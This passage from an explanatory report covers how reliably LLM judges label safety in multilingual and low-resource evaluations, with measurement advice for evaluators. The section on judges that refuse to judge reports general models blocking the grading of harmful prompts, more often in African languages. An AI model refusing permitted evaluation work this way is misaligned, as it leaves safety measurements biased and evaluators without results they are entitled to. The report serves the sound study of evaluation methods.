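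Across the six languages, the more deflections the speakers found, the less often GPT-4.1 agreed with them, without exception. The judge may find it hard to tell an irrelevant or garbled reply from a refusal or a harmful one. Akinode and colleagues suggest that Amharic is difficult for judges because tokenisers split its script, Ge'ez, inefficiently, but GPT-4.1 did almost as badly in Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet. These explanations are hard to separate with six languages, because a language that the tested models write badly is probably also one that the judge reads badly.

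The newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 in five languages but worse in Swahili, by 4.5 points for Gemini 3.5 and 7.8 for Claude Opus 5. Upgrading a Swahili judge because of the better average might therefore make it less accurate.

Disagreement among the speakers limits how well any judge could do. In 85 cases, all three speakers chose different labels, and Akinode and colleagues left these cases out of the comparison. Of these, 36 were in Amharic, or 14.4% of the Amharic replies. Three people picking among the three labels at random would all differ about 22% of the time, so the Amharic reference labels may be quite unreliable. Leaving out the hardest cases also raises the judge's measured agreement. GPT-4.1's agreement in Amharic would have been 49% if these cases had counted as errors.

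Disagreement among the speakers can't explain the poor result in Igbo, where all three differed on only 4 of the 250 replies. Unlike the judge, the speakers saw the English original of each prompt as well as the translation, which gave them an advantage.

The share of replies given each label gives some indication of how many harmful replies the judge missed, which the agreement figures don't show. The table compares the speakers' labels for the 1,500 replies with GPT-4.1's labels for replies to all the prompts, from the same models and in the same languages.

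| Label | Speakers, 50 prompts | GPT-4.1, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 34.9% | 65.9% |
| Harmful | 32.7% | 18.4% |
| Deflected | 32.3% | 15.8% |

The speakers labelled 47.0% of GPT-4o's replies harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled no more than 29% of them harmful on any of the benchmark's three sets of prompts. Akinode and colleagues describe the sample of 50 prompts as representative. Even if those prompts were harder than average, that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. GPT-4.1 probably mistook many harmful and deflected replies for refusals. If so, the benchmark's published rates of harmful completions in African languages, which rely on GPT-4.1's labels, are too low.

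### Regulated advice and violence

Native speakers are expensive to hire, so some researchers compare judges with one another instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study from Canada and Singapore, compared six judges. GPT-4o mini replied to 300 English requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and to 56 requests related to violence, self-harm and crime. The researchers then translated the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every reply, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it gave enough warnings.

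The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows how much alpha can differ from the share of matching verdicts.

| Comparison | Matching verdicts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command A across six languages: is the regulated advice safe? | 98.7% | 0.09 |
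| Gemma 3 across six languages: is the reply to a regulated request a refusal? | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Six judges in English: is the regulated advice safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Six judges in English: is the reply on violence safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Six judges in Telugu: is the reply on violence safe? | 90.3% | 0.42 |

The low alphas in the first two rows mostly reflect rare labels, because Command A and Gemma 3 gave nearly the same answer every time. These results don't show that the two judges are erratic, or that they could recognise an unsafe reply.

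The third row reflects a real disagreement between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the others called most of it safe. If five judges had called every reply safe and the sixth had called every reply unsafe, 67% of the pairs of verdicts would have matched, which is close to the actual 73.8%.

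The disagreement seems to come more from different standards for unsafe advice than from a failure to understand the replies. A bank that forbids its chatbot to give personal financial advice would want Haiku's standard, while a budgeting service might not. If the prompt doesn't specify a standard, the reported rate of unsafe advice depends on the choice of judge and could be anywhere from very low to more than half.

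The judges also disagreed about the requests, which they could label safe, dual-use or unsafe. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of the English requests in the regulated group safe, while Gemma 3 labelled 13% safe and 59% dual-use.

The judges may have agreed more on violence because of the replies rather than the subject. GPT-4o mini mostly refused requests about violence or gave standard disclaimers, and both are easy to recognise. It is unclear whether the judges would also agree about detailed replies that gave real help with violence.

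The study shows that the judges can't all be right by the same standard, but without reference labels it can't show which one is right. It also illustrates why consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o mini, which had written the replies being judged, was the most consistent judge of whether the regulated advice was safe, giving the same verdict on every reply in all six languages.

The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi to find out why they differed. Some replies gave a firm answer, such as a predicted credit score, without a disclaimer, and the judge often failed to flag them. In one case, it rated the Hindi translation of a reply unsafe for lacking warnings but rated the English original safe. DeLucia and colleagues found that clinical judges have the same difficulty with missing information.

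### Better results in South Asian languages

The most favourable large test is *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language. The prompts are about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and a quarter are harmless. Ten models produced 60,000 replies, which GPT-4o labelled safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them.

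| Language | Kappa between judge and annotators |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 0.67 |
| Marathi, Urdu | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 0.64 |
| Gujarati, Kannada, Telugu | 0.63 |
| Malayalam, Odia | 0.61 |
| Punjabi | 0.60 |
| Nepali | 0.57 |

GPT-4o agreed with annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.67. With about 250 replies per language, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The gap between Hindi and Nepali may be real, but most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

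The type of prompt affected agreement about as much as the language did. Kappa was 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts.

Some of the disagreements probably don't affect the measured rate of unsafe replies. GPT-4o's instructions defined "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, but "refusal" was also a separate label, so a judge and an annotator could label the same harmless refusal differently.

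The harmful replies that the judge accepted are more worrying. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 replies in detail and found 33 unsafe ones labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of all replies unsafe. If that share also holds for the 400, the judge caught about 60 of 93 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of about 64%. This rough estimate suggests that a judge can come close to human agreement and still miss about a third of the unsafe replies.

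The judge may also have had an easier task than in the multinational exercise. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut off each reply at 200 tokens, so a reply that began with a warning often had little room left for harmful details.

Human and automatic results were also fairly close in *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026). A judge rated 73% of 400 replies in four Indian languages as harmful, and human annotators rated 67% as harmful. Similar totals don't prove that they flagged the same replies.

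### Why the results differ

The number of labels alone can change how reliable a judge appears. The Japanese annotators and the judge agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 93% of the 800 cases. If acceptable replies are also divided into refusals and other replies, agreement on the same cases falls to 73%, because the judge failed to recognise 159 refusals. This 20-point drop is larger than the gap between GPT-4.1's results in Hausa and Amharic. A judge with 65% agreement on three labels may therefore be no worse than one with 85% agreement on two.

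The results for Swahili and Telugu show how much can depend on the test:

- In Swahili, the judge and the annotators differed in no more than 5% of cases in the multinational exercise, but GPT-4.1 differed from the speakers in 20% of cases on *TukaBench*.
- Telugu had the second-highest discrepancy in the multinational exercise, but its kappa in *IndicSafe* was exactly average.

The sampling also differed. All 50 prompts in the African test were harmful, and the five models often gave unclear replies. *IndicSafe* has many harmless prompts, which usually lead to replies that are easy to label. The Swahili annotators in the multinational exercise worked from documents showing the judge's verdicts, while the speakers in the African test labelled the replies independently. Some of the gap may also be due to the use of different judges. GPT-4.1 graded the Swahili replies on *TukaBench* and GPT-4o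 graded those in *IndicSafe*, while the judge in the multinational exercise is unnamed.

Language still affects how often a judge agrees with speakers. GPT-4.1 graded replies to the same 50 prompts from the same five models in all six African languages, and its agreement ranged from 57% to 80% across languages. But the replies also differed, because the models deflected far more often in some languages than in others. To isolate the judge's ability in a language, researchers would need people to label closely matched replies in each one.

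Most of the evidence suggests that judges miss harmful replies more often than they flag safe ones. The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable replies in Japanese, and misses outnumbered false alarms by about two to one in *IndicSafe*. The label shares in the African test suggest the same pattern. The exceptions are the Swahili false alarms and *IndicSafeEval*, where the judge counted more harmful replies than people did in all four languages. Mondal and colleagues used prompts designed to persuade models to comply, and about two-thirds of the replies in their human check were harmful, so a judge that leaned towards "harmful" would usually have been right.

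These studies recruited annotators for their knowledge of the languages rather than for expertise in chemistry, biology or medicine. They could tell whether a reply seemed to help with a dangerous request, but not necessarily whether its instructions would work. A judge's good agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that it can assess replies about pathogens or toxic chemicals, where one technical detail may decide whether a reply is dangerous.

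## Choosing and setting up the judge

An evaluator can switch judges, change the language of the instructions, add material to the prompt or combine several judges. Most of these changes have improved results in one test and worsened them in another, so published studies are more useful for choosing which setups to try than for choosing the final one.

### The language of the instructions

The judge's instructions can be in a different language from the response. If they are in English, one prompt can serve every language. If they are in the target language, the judge doesn't have to match an English definition to, for example, Hausa wording, but someone has to translate and check each version.

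*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared the two options using four open models as judges. Most of the texts they scored were human-written reference answers, which should score close to 5 out of 5. Switching to the target language raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and those of the two Qwen 2.5 judges by 0.20 and 0.10.

Gemma's gain is less impressive than it looks because its scores were unusually low with the plain English prompt, and the other prompting methods also brought them back to normal. Aya's biggest drop was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor Yoruba instructions may partly explain the drop, although the same instructions hardly affected the Qwen judges.

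A higher score may only mean that a judge is more generous. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores for 12,565 machine translations involving 11 African languages, which were the study's only human labels outside English.

| Setup | Aya Expanse (32B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen 2.5 (32B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, with a note not to penalise other languages | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
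| English instructions to act as a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Instructions in the target language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translating into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Instructions in the target language worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya. The study had no human labels for summaries, answers or maths in the African languages and didn't cover safety verdicts, so it can't show which language is better for a safety rubric.

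*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) found a clearer advantage for English rubrics in judges trained to grade Spanish and Basque text. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained on English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with reference scores from GPT-4o, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on translated rubrics. But on a second test with human scores, the language of the training rubrics made little difference to the correlation.

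English instructions are a sensible starting point, and a target-language version is the next option to try. The choice of judge probably matters more. In the study of prompting methods, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, while the prompting method explained 1.2%. Particular combinations of judge and method explained another 5.6%, so a prompt that suits one judge may not suit another.

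### Translating the response first

Another option is to translate the response into English and have the judge grade the translation. This is attractive when a judge reads the language poorly, but the judge can't see what the translation has changed:

- A translator may turn gibberish into a sensible sentence, so that a deflection looks like a real answer.
- It may soften a threat or leave out a dangerous detail.
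- The English text no longer shows that a reply to a Cantonese prompt was in Mandarin.

In the table above, translating first gave a lower correlation than the English instructions for all four judges. Two features of that test probably made translation look worse than it would in a safety evaluation. First, the judge translated within the same prompt, and a dedicated translation system might do better. Second, the task was to grade the quality of translations, and awkward Swahili may disappear when a model puts it into English. That loss would matter less in a safety evaluation, where the verdict depends more on meaning than on style.

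*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared Gemma 3's verdicts on original responses with its verdicts on English translations. The two sets of verdicts were close for high- and medium-resource languages but differed slightly more for Zulu, which suggests that the translations lost some information.

A project with a few bilingual reviewers can run the judge on both language versions of each response and send the reviewers those with conflicting verdicts. The reviewers also need to see a sample of responses with matching verdicts, because a judge can miss the same harm in both languages.

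### General models and fine-tuned judges

A general model has broad knowledge and can follow almost any rubric, but a strong one may be expensive to run on millions of responses. A fine-tuned judge, which developers have trained further on graded examples, can be much smaller and cheaper, but it may only work well on responses like those in its training data.

Zubiaga and colleagues tested how far this training carries over. They translated 100,000 graded English examples into Spanish and Basque and trained judges on all three languages. The first test used responses that GPT-4o had written to deserve a particular score, and that intended score was the reference label. The training examples were made in a similar way. The second test used a different set of responses, scored by people. The table shows the correlations for Basque. Latxa is a version of Llama adapted to Basque.

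| Judge | Test similar to the training data | Different test with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, after fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, before fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, after fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, no fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The small fine-tuned judge did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on the first test, but its correlation on the second was only half as high as GPT-5.2's. Fine-tuning made the 70-billion-parameter judge better on the first test and worse on the second. Another table in the paper gives different figures for some of these judges, but those figures also show that fine-tuning helped on the first test.

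Neither test is ideal. The first mostly shows that a judge can learn to reproduce GPT-4o's intended scores. In the second, people scored the English originals, while the judges read Basque translations. But the drop after fine-tuning is a serious warning for safety work, because the large judge gave the top score more often as training went on, and its agreement with people on harmlessness also fell.

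For a low-resource language, starting with a model already adapted to the language may work better than translating the training data. A Basque-adapted model trained on English examples reached a correlation of 0.76 on the first test, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Llama trained on Basque translations. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a team that has enough human labels for the kind of responses the judge will grade to keep some for testing.

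### Guard models and their limits

Guard models are usually cheap and fast, but their definition of "unsafe" may not match the evaluator's, and many were trained on little text in low-resource languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages. Nearly half had F1 scores of 53% or less, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best open general model, which had extra training on African languages, reached 90.6%.

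Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. These results are only for prompts, and a guard model may do better or worse on replies.

Some classifiers also have short input limits. Azime and colleagues tested an existing refusal classifier that accepts at most 512 tokens, and they suggest that this limit may have cut off long inputs. Fewer words fit within the limit in languages that tokenisers split inefficiently. At 1.3 tokens per word, 512 tokens hold about 390 words, but at 4 tokens per word they hold only 128. If a reply starts with a warning and gives harmful instructions later, the classifier may receive only the warning. Evaluators can check for this by counting how many inputs exceed the limit in each language.

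Azime and colleagues trained a replacement classifier that accepts longer inputs. Its F1 score was above 90%, while the existing classifier's was below 70%. However, every harmful prompt in their data was paired with a refusal and every harmless prompt with an answer. The new classifier saw both prompt and response, so it could have scored well by identifying harmful prompts and ignoring the responses. The test therefore can't show whether it would detect a model complying with a harmful request.

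### Judges that refuse to judge

General models have a different problem. Their own safeguards may stop them from grading harmful material. Azime and colleagues tried three judges and counted how often a judgment still failed or was blocked after up to three retries.

| Judge | Harmful prompts in English | Harmful prompts in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
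| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Gemini never failed on harmless prompts, so an evaluator who dropped its blocked cases would remove only responses to harmful prompts. The measured rate of unsafe responses would probably be too low, and more so in the African languages than in English. Blocked cases need a verdict from another judge or from people, and the evaluator should report how many there were.

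Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and asked people to check its labels in three of the ten languages. The reviewers accepted 92–95% of the labels in Amharic, 94–96% in Swahili and 87–90% in Yoruba. These rates are encouraging, but the reviewers could see the judge's labels, as the Japanese annotators could in the multinational exercise. The check also left out Wolof and Twi, the two languages with the least web text.

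### Rubrics, reference answers and worked examples

Additions to the prompt can supply some of the knowledge that a judge lacks. Which one to use depends on what is missing.

| What the judge lacks | What can supply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The standard to apply | A rubric | Any personal investment advice counts as unsafe. |
| Facts that apply to many responses | A rubric | A list of medicines that need a prescription in Kenya |
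| The correct answer to a particular question | A reference answer from a qualified person | The right dose for a patient with kidney failure |
| How the standard applies to difficult cases | Worked examples | A reply that gives a warning and then harmful instructions, with the label "unsafe" |
| The ability to read the language | None of these | Choose another judge or translate the response. |

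The judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* used different standards for financial and other regulated advice, and a rubric could have resolved much of their disagreement. A more detailed rubric doesn't always help, though. On reading questions, Fu and Liu raised GPT-4o's kappa across languages from 0.25 to 0.32 by asking for a short explanation with each grade under a simple rubric. When they gave it detailed rules for each grade, kappa fell to 0.22. Both changes had little effect on translation tasks, and the experiment measured only consistency.

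Reference answers work best when a question has one correct answer. For open-ended medical advice, it is usually more practical to list the facts a reply must contain to be safe and the claims that would make it dangerous. Qualified people need to write this list.

Worked examples can show a judge what a polite refusal looks like in Farsi or how to label a mixed reply. They can also make a judge stricter on all responses without helping it tell good ones from bad, as DeLucia and colleagues found with medical omissions.

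Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, used five worked examples per language in their RedVox benchmark, which tests how models that accept speech respond to harmful or stereotyped requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The judge, GPT-5.5, labelled replies as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels for 250 replies.

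The judge labelled 29 of the 51 unsafe replies unsafe, a sensitivity of 57%, and most of the others controversial. The results therefore depend heavily on whether an evaluator counts "controversial" as a flag. If it counts, the judge flagged at least 47 of the 51 unsafe replies and 78 of the 98 that people had called either unsafe or controversial (80%), with 8 false alarms among the 152 safe replies. These counts follow from the published precision and recall figures.

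GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels more than the guard model Qwen3Guard did. With controversial and unsafe replies combined, GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.68 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that is more reliable than kappa when some labels are rare. Qwen3Guard did better only in Spanish, and with 50 replies per language that difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the overall gap may come from different definitions of unsafe content, because about a third of the benchmark is about stereotypes, which safety policies often leave out.

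Savoldi and colleagues didn't run the judge without the examples in its prompt, so their results don't measure how much the examples helped. All five languages they tested also have plenty of training data. An evaluator working in Igbo would have to test the same prompt with and without examples to find out whether the examples are worth including.

### One judge or several

A majority vote among judges can cancel out errors that only one of them makes. Fu and Liu tested this with Aya Expanse, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, comparing the vote's consistency across languages with that of each judge alone. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for the yes-or-no verdicts.

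| Task | Worst judge | Majority vote | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The vote was much more consistent than the worst judge on every task except translation, where it didn't help. It beat the best judge only on dialogue and summaries. Voting is therefore useful protection for someone who can't tell which judge is worst. If some human labels are available, it may be better to find the best judge and use it alone. When the judges graded from 1 to 5, however, the vote was hardly better than the worst judge on dialogue and slightly worse than the worst judge on maths.

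These figures measure consistency, and a vote improves accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges grade 100 unsafe replies, and each catches 80. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 90 (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). Now suppose all three judges miss the same 15 replies because of unfamiliar slang, and each independently misses five others. The vote then catches about 84, and adding more judges that also miss those 15 could not raise the total above 85.

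| Errors | Each judge catches | Majority vote catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 90 |
| 15 of each judge's 20 misses shared | 80 | 84 |
| All misses shared | 80 | 80 |
| Independent, but the judges are weak | 40 | 35 |

The last row is especially relevant to low-resource languages. When each judge misses most of the unsafe replies, a majority vote misses even more. Flagging every reply that at least one of the three judges flags would catch 78 unsafe replies instead of 35. But if each judge also wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, again independently, this rule would wrongly flag 14% of them.

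Judges tend to share errors, as the mediation study suggested. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the votes of nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A panel can also agree closely with people and still miss many of the cases it should flag. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of three models matched human labels about 94% of the time, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. The panel's own labels probably determined which responses went into each group. If so, the 94% is weak evidence of the panel's sensitivity. Suppose a panel flags 500 of 10,000 responses and is right about 94% of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. It catches 470 harmful responses but misses 570, so its sensitivity is only 45%.

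### Comparing candidate setups

Once people have labelled a set of responses, an evaluator can compare setups in a few steps:

1. Choose a small number of candidates, such as two general models, each with English and target-language instructions, and a guard model. Record the exact model version and prompt for each.
2. Split the labelled responses into a development set and a held-out set, keeping all responses to the same prompt together. Use only the development set to revise rubrics, choose worked examples or fine-tune.
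3. Write down the selection rule before looking at the held-out results. For example, choose the setup with the highest sensitivity among those with a specificity of at least 90%, and count a blocked verdict as an error.
4. Run every setup on the same held-out responses, and count misses and false alarms separately for each language and criterion.
5. Check whether the difference between the best two setups could be chance, using the responses on which they disagree.
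6. Measure the chosen setup again on new human labels.

For step 5, suppose that one setup catches 80 of 100 unsafe replies and another catches 74. The first catches ten that the second misses, and the second catches four that the first misses. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the evaluator has little reason to prefer the first on sensitivity alone. The evaluator could reasonably choose between them based on cost or the number of false alarms.

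Step 6 is necessary because the winning setup's score in a comparison is usually partly due to luck. If ten setups all had a true sensitivity of 75% and made independent errors on 100 unsafe replies, the highest score would average about 82%. The inflation would be smaller if the setups made similar errors, but the evaluator can't tell how much smaller without new labels.

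## Building a human reference set and measuring agreement

A comparison between LLM judges can be only as accurate as the human labels it uses. If the annotators misread the dialect or lack the medical knowledge, an accurate judge may score lower than one that makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

### Choosing the annotators

Annotators need to know the variety of the language the replies should use. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to assess 199 AI-generated picture stories about everyday life with diabetes. The stories for the Xichangana community in Mozambique were in Portuguese. One reader noticed that they used the gerund far too often, a Brazilian habit that a Brazilian reader would probably not have flagged.

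Ochieng and colleagues chose people who identified with the community, had lived in its region and used its language natively or regularly. Those criteria suit a test of cultural fit, but meeting them doesn't qualify someone to check a drug dose. Ochieng and colleagues say health content also needs a medical review.

For medical advice in Amharic, the ideal annotator is a clinician who speaks Amharic. If a project can find only one or two, other Amharic speakers can label whether each reply is a refusal, an answer or gibberish, so the clinicians can focus on labeling how dangerous the replies are. A clinician who doesn't read Amharic has to work from a human translation, and a second bilingual person should check its doses and warnings against the original.

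The annotators should not be the people who translated the prompts. A translator knows what the English prompt meant and may read that meaning into an unclear translation. Translators may also be reluctant to report faults in their own translations.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* advises researchers to record how they selected the annotators, which population the annotators represent, and what language competence and domain expertise the annotators have. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between the judge and the annotators is more likely to be the judge's error or the annotators'.

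### Collecting the labels

The annotators work from a written guide that defines the labels and gives the correct label for a set of borderline cases. Useful cases include a warning followed by instructions, a refusal that starts with a long explanation, and a mostly incoherent reply with one dangerous sentence.

Annotators also need practice with the guide. Ochieng and colleagues held a one-hour introduction, gave the annotators a week to work through 20 practice stories, and discussed the disagreements with them for an hour. Each annotator then assessed about 40 stories alone. Practice items should stay out of the reference set, because the annotators have already discussed them.

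Annotators should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's labels. Otherwise, they might simply go along with a verdict, as the Japanese annotators in the multinational exercise may have done.

Three annotators per reply is a sensible minimum, because three people always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question. They can still all disagree when there are three possible labels, and an even number of annotators can split equally. On a graded scale, an even number can also produce a median halfway between two grades, which a judge that gives whole grades can never match.

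Leaving out tied replies makes the judge look better, as it did for GPT-4.1 in Amharic. A better approach is to ask another qualified person to settle each tie, again without seeing the judge's verdict, and to record that the reply was contested. If nobody is available, the evaluator can calculate the results twice, counting the tied replies first as unsafe and then as safe.

### Sampling the replies

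A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it may contain very few harmful replies. If 5% of replies are harmful, a sample of 200 will include only about ten harmful ones. Evaluators therefore often use the judge's verdicts to choose the sample, taking as many flagged replies as unflagged ones. The sample then contains more harmful replies, but it no longer has the same mix as the full set.

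The human check in *When Safety Speaks a Language* apparently used such a sample, with 100 responses of each kind per language and about 94% agreement between people and the panel of three judges. Suppose that the 94% holds in both groups and that the judges flag 10% of all responses. The 10% is hypothetical, but it is close to the 10.9% that the judges flagged for one model in Hindi. For a set of 10,000 responses, the calculation looks like this:

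| | All responses | Labelled by people | Harmful among those labelled | Each labelled response represents | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 94 | 10 | 940 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 100 | 6 | 90 | 540 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | | 1,480 |

The judges flag 94 of the 100 harmful responses in the sample, but an estimated 940 of 1,480, or about 64%, in the full set. The rate is lower for the full set because the sample contains only one in 90 of the unflagged responses, so each miss in the sample represents 90 in the full set.

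To reweight a sample, an evaluator divides the size of each group by the number of labelled responses from it, and counts each of those responses that many times. The same weights apply to specificity, kappa and any comparison with human annotators. The evaluator can also use the weighted labels to correct the reported rate of harmful responses.

The judges' sensitivity depends heavily on how often they flag a response. In the study, they flagged between 4.7% of responses (Gemma 2 in Arabic) and 50.9% (Qwen 2.5 in Hindi). If the 94% agreement held for both flagged and unflagged responses in every case, sensitivity would range from 44% to 94%.

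An average agreement of 94% can also hide a difference between flagged and unflagged responses. Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses. If human labels match 98% of the flagged verdicts and 90% of the others, the judge's sensitivity is 52%. If those two rates are swapped, its sensitivity is 83%. Evaluators therefore need to publish the agreement for each group and the share of responses that the judge flagged.

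The misses are also the least certain part of the estimate. If six of 100 labelled unflagged responses are harmful, the true share among all unflagged responses could be about 3% to 12%. Sensitivity could then be anywhere from 46% to 79%, even ignoring the uncertainty about the flagged responses. Labelling 400 unflagged responses and finding the same share of misses would narrow that range to 54–72%. Extra labels therefore usually improve the estimate more when they are added to the unflagged group.

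A second judge can help the evaluator learn more from the same number of human labels. If it flags 500 of the 9,000 responses that the first judge passed, the evaluator can sample more heavily from those 500 and weight them separately. The remaining 8,500 still need a random sample, because both judges may miss the same harm.

### Comparing the judge with a person

Qualified people also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement score means little without a human score to compare it with. Both scores must be measured against the same labels, because a majority verdict is easier to agree with than a single person's. The usual method is to leave out one annotator, compare that person's labels and the judge's labels with the majority of the remaining annotators, and repeat this for each annotator.

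This works better with four annotators than with three. When one of four is left out, the remaining three always have a majority on a yes-or-no question, whereas two annotators have none if they disagree. A project that can't afford four labels for every reply can collect them for a random subset.

Suppose an annotator catches, on average, 85% of the replies that the other three call unsafe, and the judge catches 64%. The judge is then 21 percentage points behind a person, although it would be unreasonable to expect it to catch every unsafe reply.

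Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each reply, work out how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the absent person. Whichever has more agreement wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the judge's win rate is higher than the person's win rate minus an allowance for the cost of human labels. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
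4. Repeat this for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. Their test includes an allowance in favor of the LLM judge, which is largest in fields that need experts. An allowance of that size is questionable for safety work, because mistakes in those fields can do the most damage.

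The basic test can also give the wrong result when harm is rare. Suppose that 5% of replies are unsafe and that three annotators each label 95% of the unsafe replies and 95% of the safe ones correctly, with independent errors. A judge that labels everything safe would then have the same win rate as each annotator, about 96%, because it misses unsafe replies about as often as an annotator labels a safe one unsafe. With 100 replies, the judge would usually pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is the one to use here.

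A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), suits projects in which different people label different replies. It repeatedly resamples the replies, draws three human labels for each, replaces one of them with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if, after allowing for sampling error, the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%. About 100 replies are often enough, but yes-or-no labels need more.

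The judge that labels everything safe would fail this test. In the same example, it would reduce alpha from 0.45 to 0.20, far more than the permitted loss of about 0.06. But a judge that caught 60% of the unsafe replies and correctly labeled 99% of the safe ones would reduce alpha only to 0.41. With enough replies, it would pass the test despite missing eight times as many unsafe replies as each annotator does, because its low number of false alarms makes up for the misses. Someone making a safety decision therefore has to check sensitivity separately, even if the judge passes.

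Omar and colleagues ran their test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and the judge passed in 71 of them with the standard prompt. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, ten of the eleven judges lowered the annotators' agreement.

The result also depends on the annotators. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of annotators. If the annotators speak two dialects and might read the replies differently, the evaluator can run the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per reply from each group.

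### Clear and contested replies

A judge may seem better than people on the replies that people find hardest to rate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets of software ratings, including one in which six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for code changes. On the half of the notes that divided the raters most, GPT-4's scores had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another.

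Most of GPT-4's lead came from an unfair comparison. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

Selecting contested items can also make a judge falsely appear to outperform human raters. If an evaluator picks items because certain people disagreed about them, those people's agreement will be low by construction, whereas the judge's labels played no part in the selection. He and colleagues showed this with summaries of computer code. When they put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person seemed to beat the other raters on the contested summaries by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. To avoid the problem, they used three raters to sort the items and three different raters to measure agreement. Over all items, the best judge in each of the three original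 studies scored below the held-out human on every criterion.

For safety labels in any language, evaluators can report the judge's results separately for replies on which the annotators were unanimous and replies on which they split. If the judge misses replies that every annotator called unsafe, human disagreement can't explain the errors. When annotators split, either verdict may be defensible. If they split much more often in one language than in the others, the annotation guide may be unclear in that language or the annotators may need more training.

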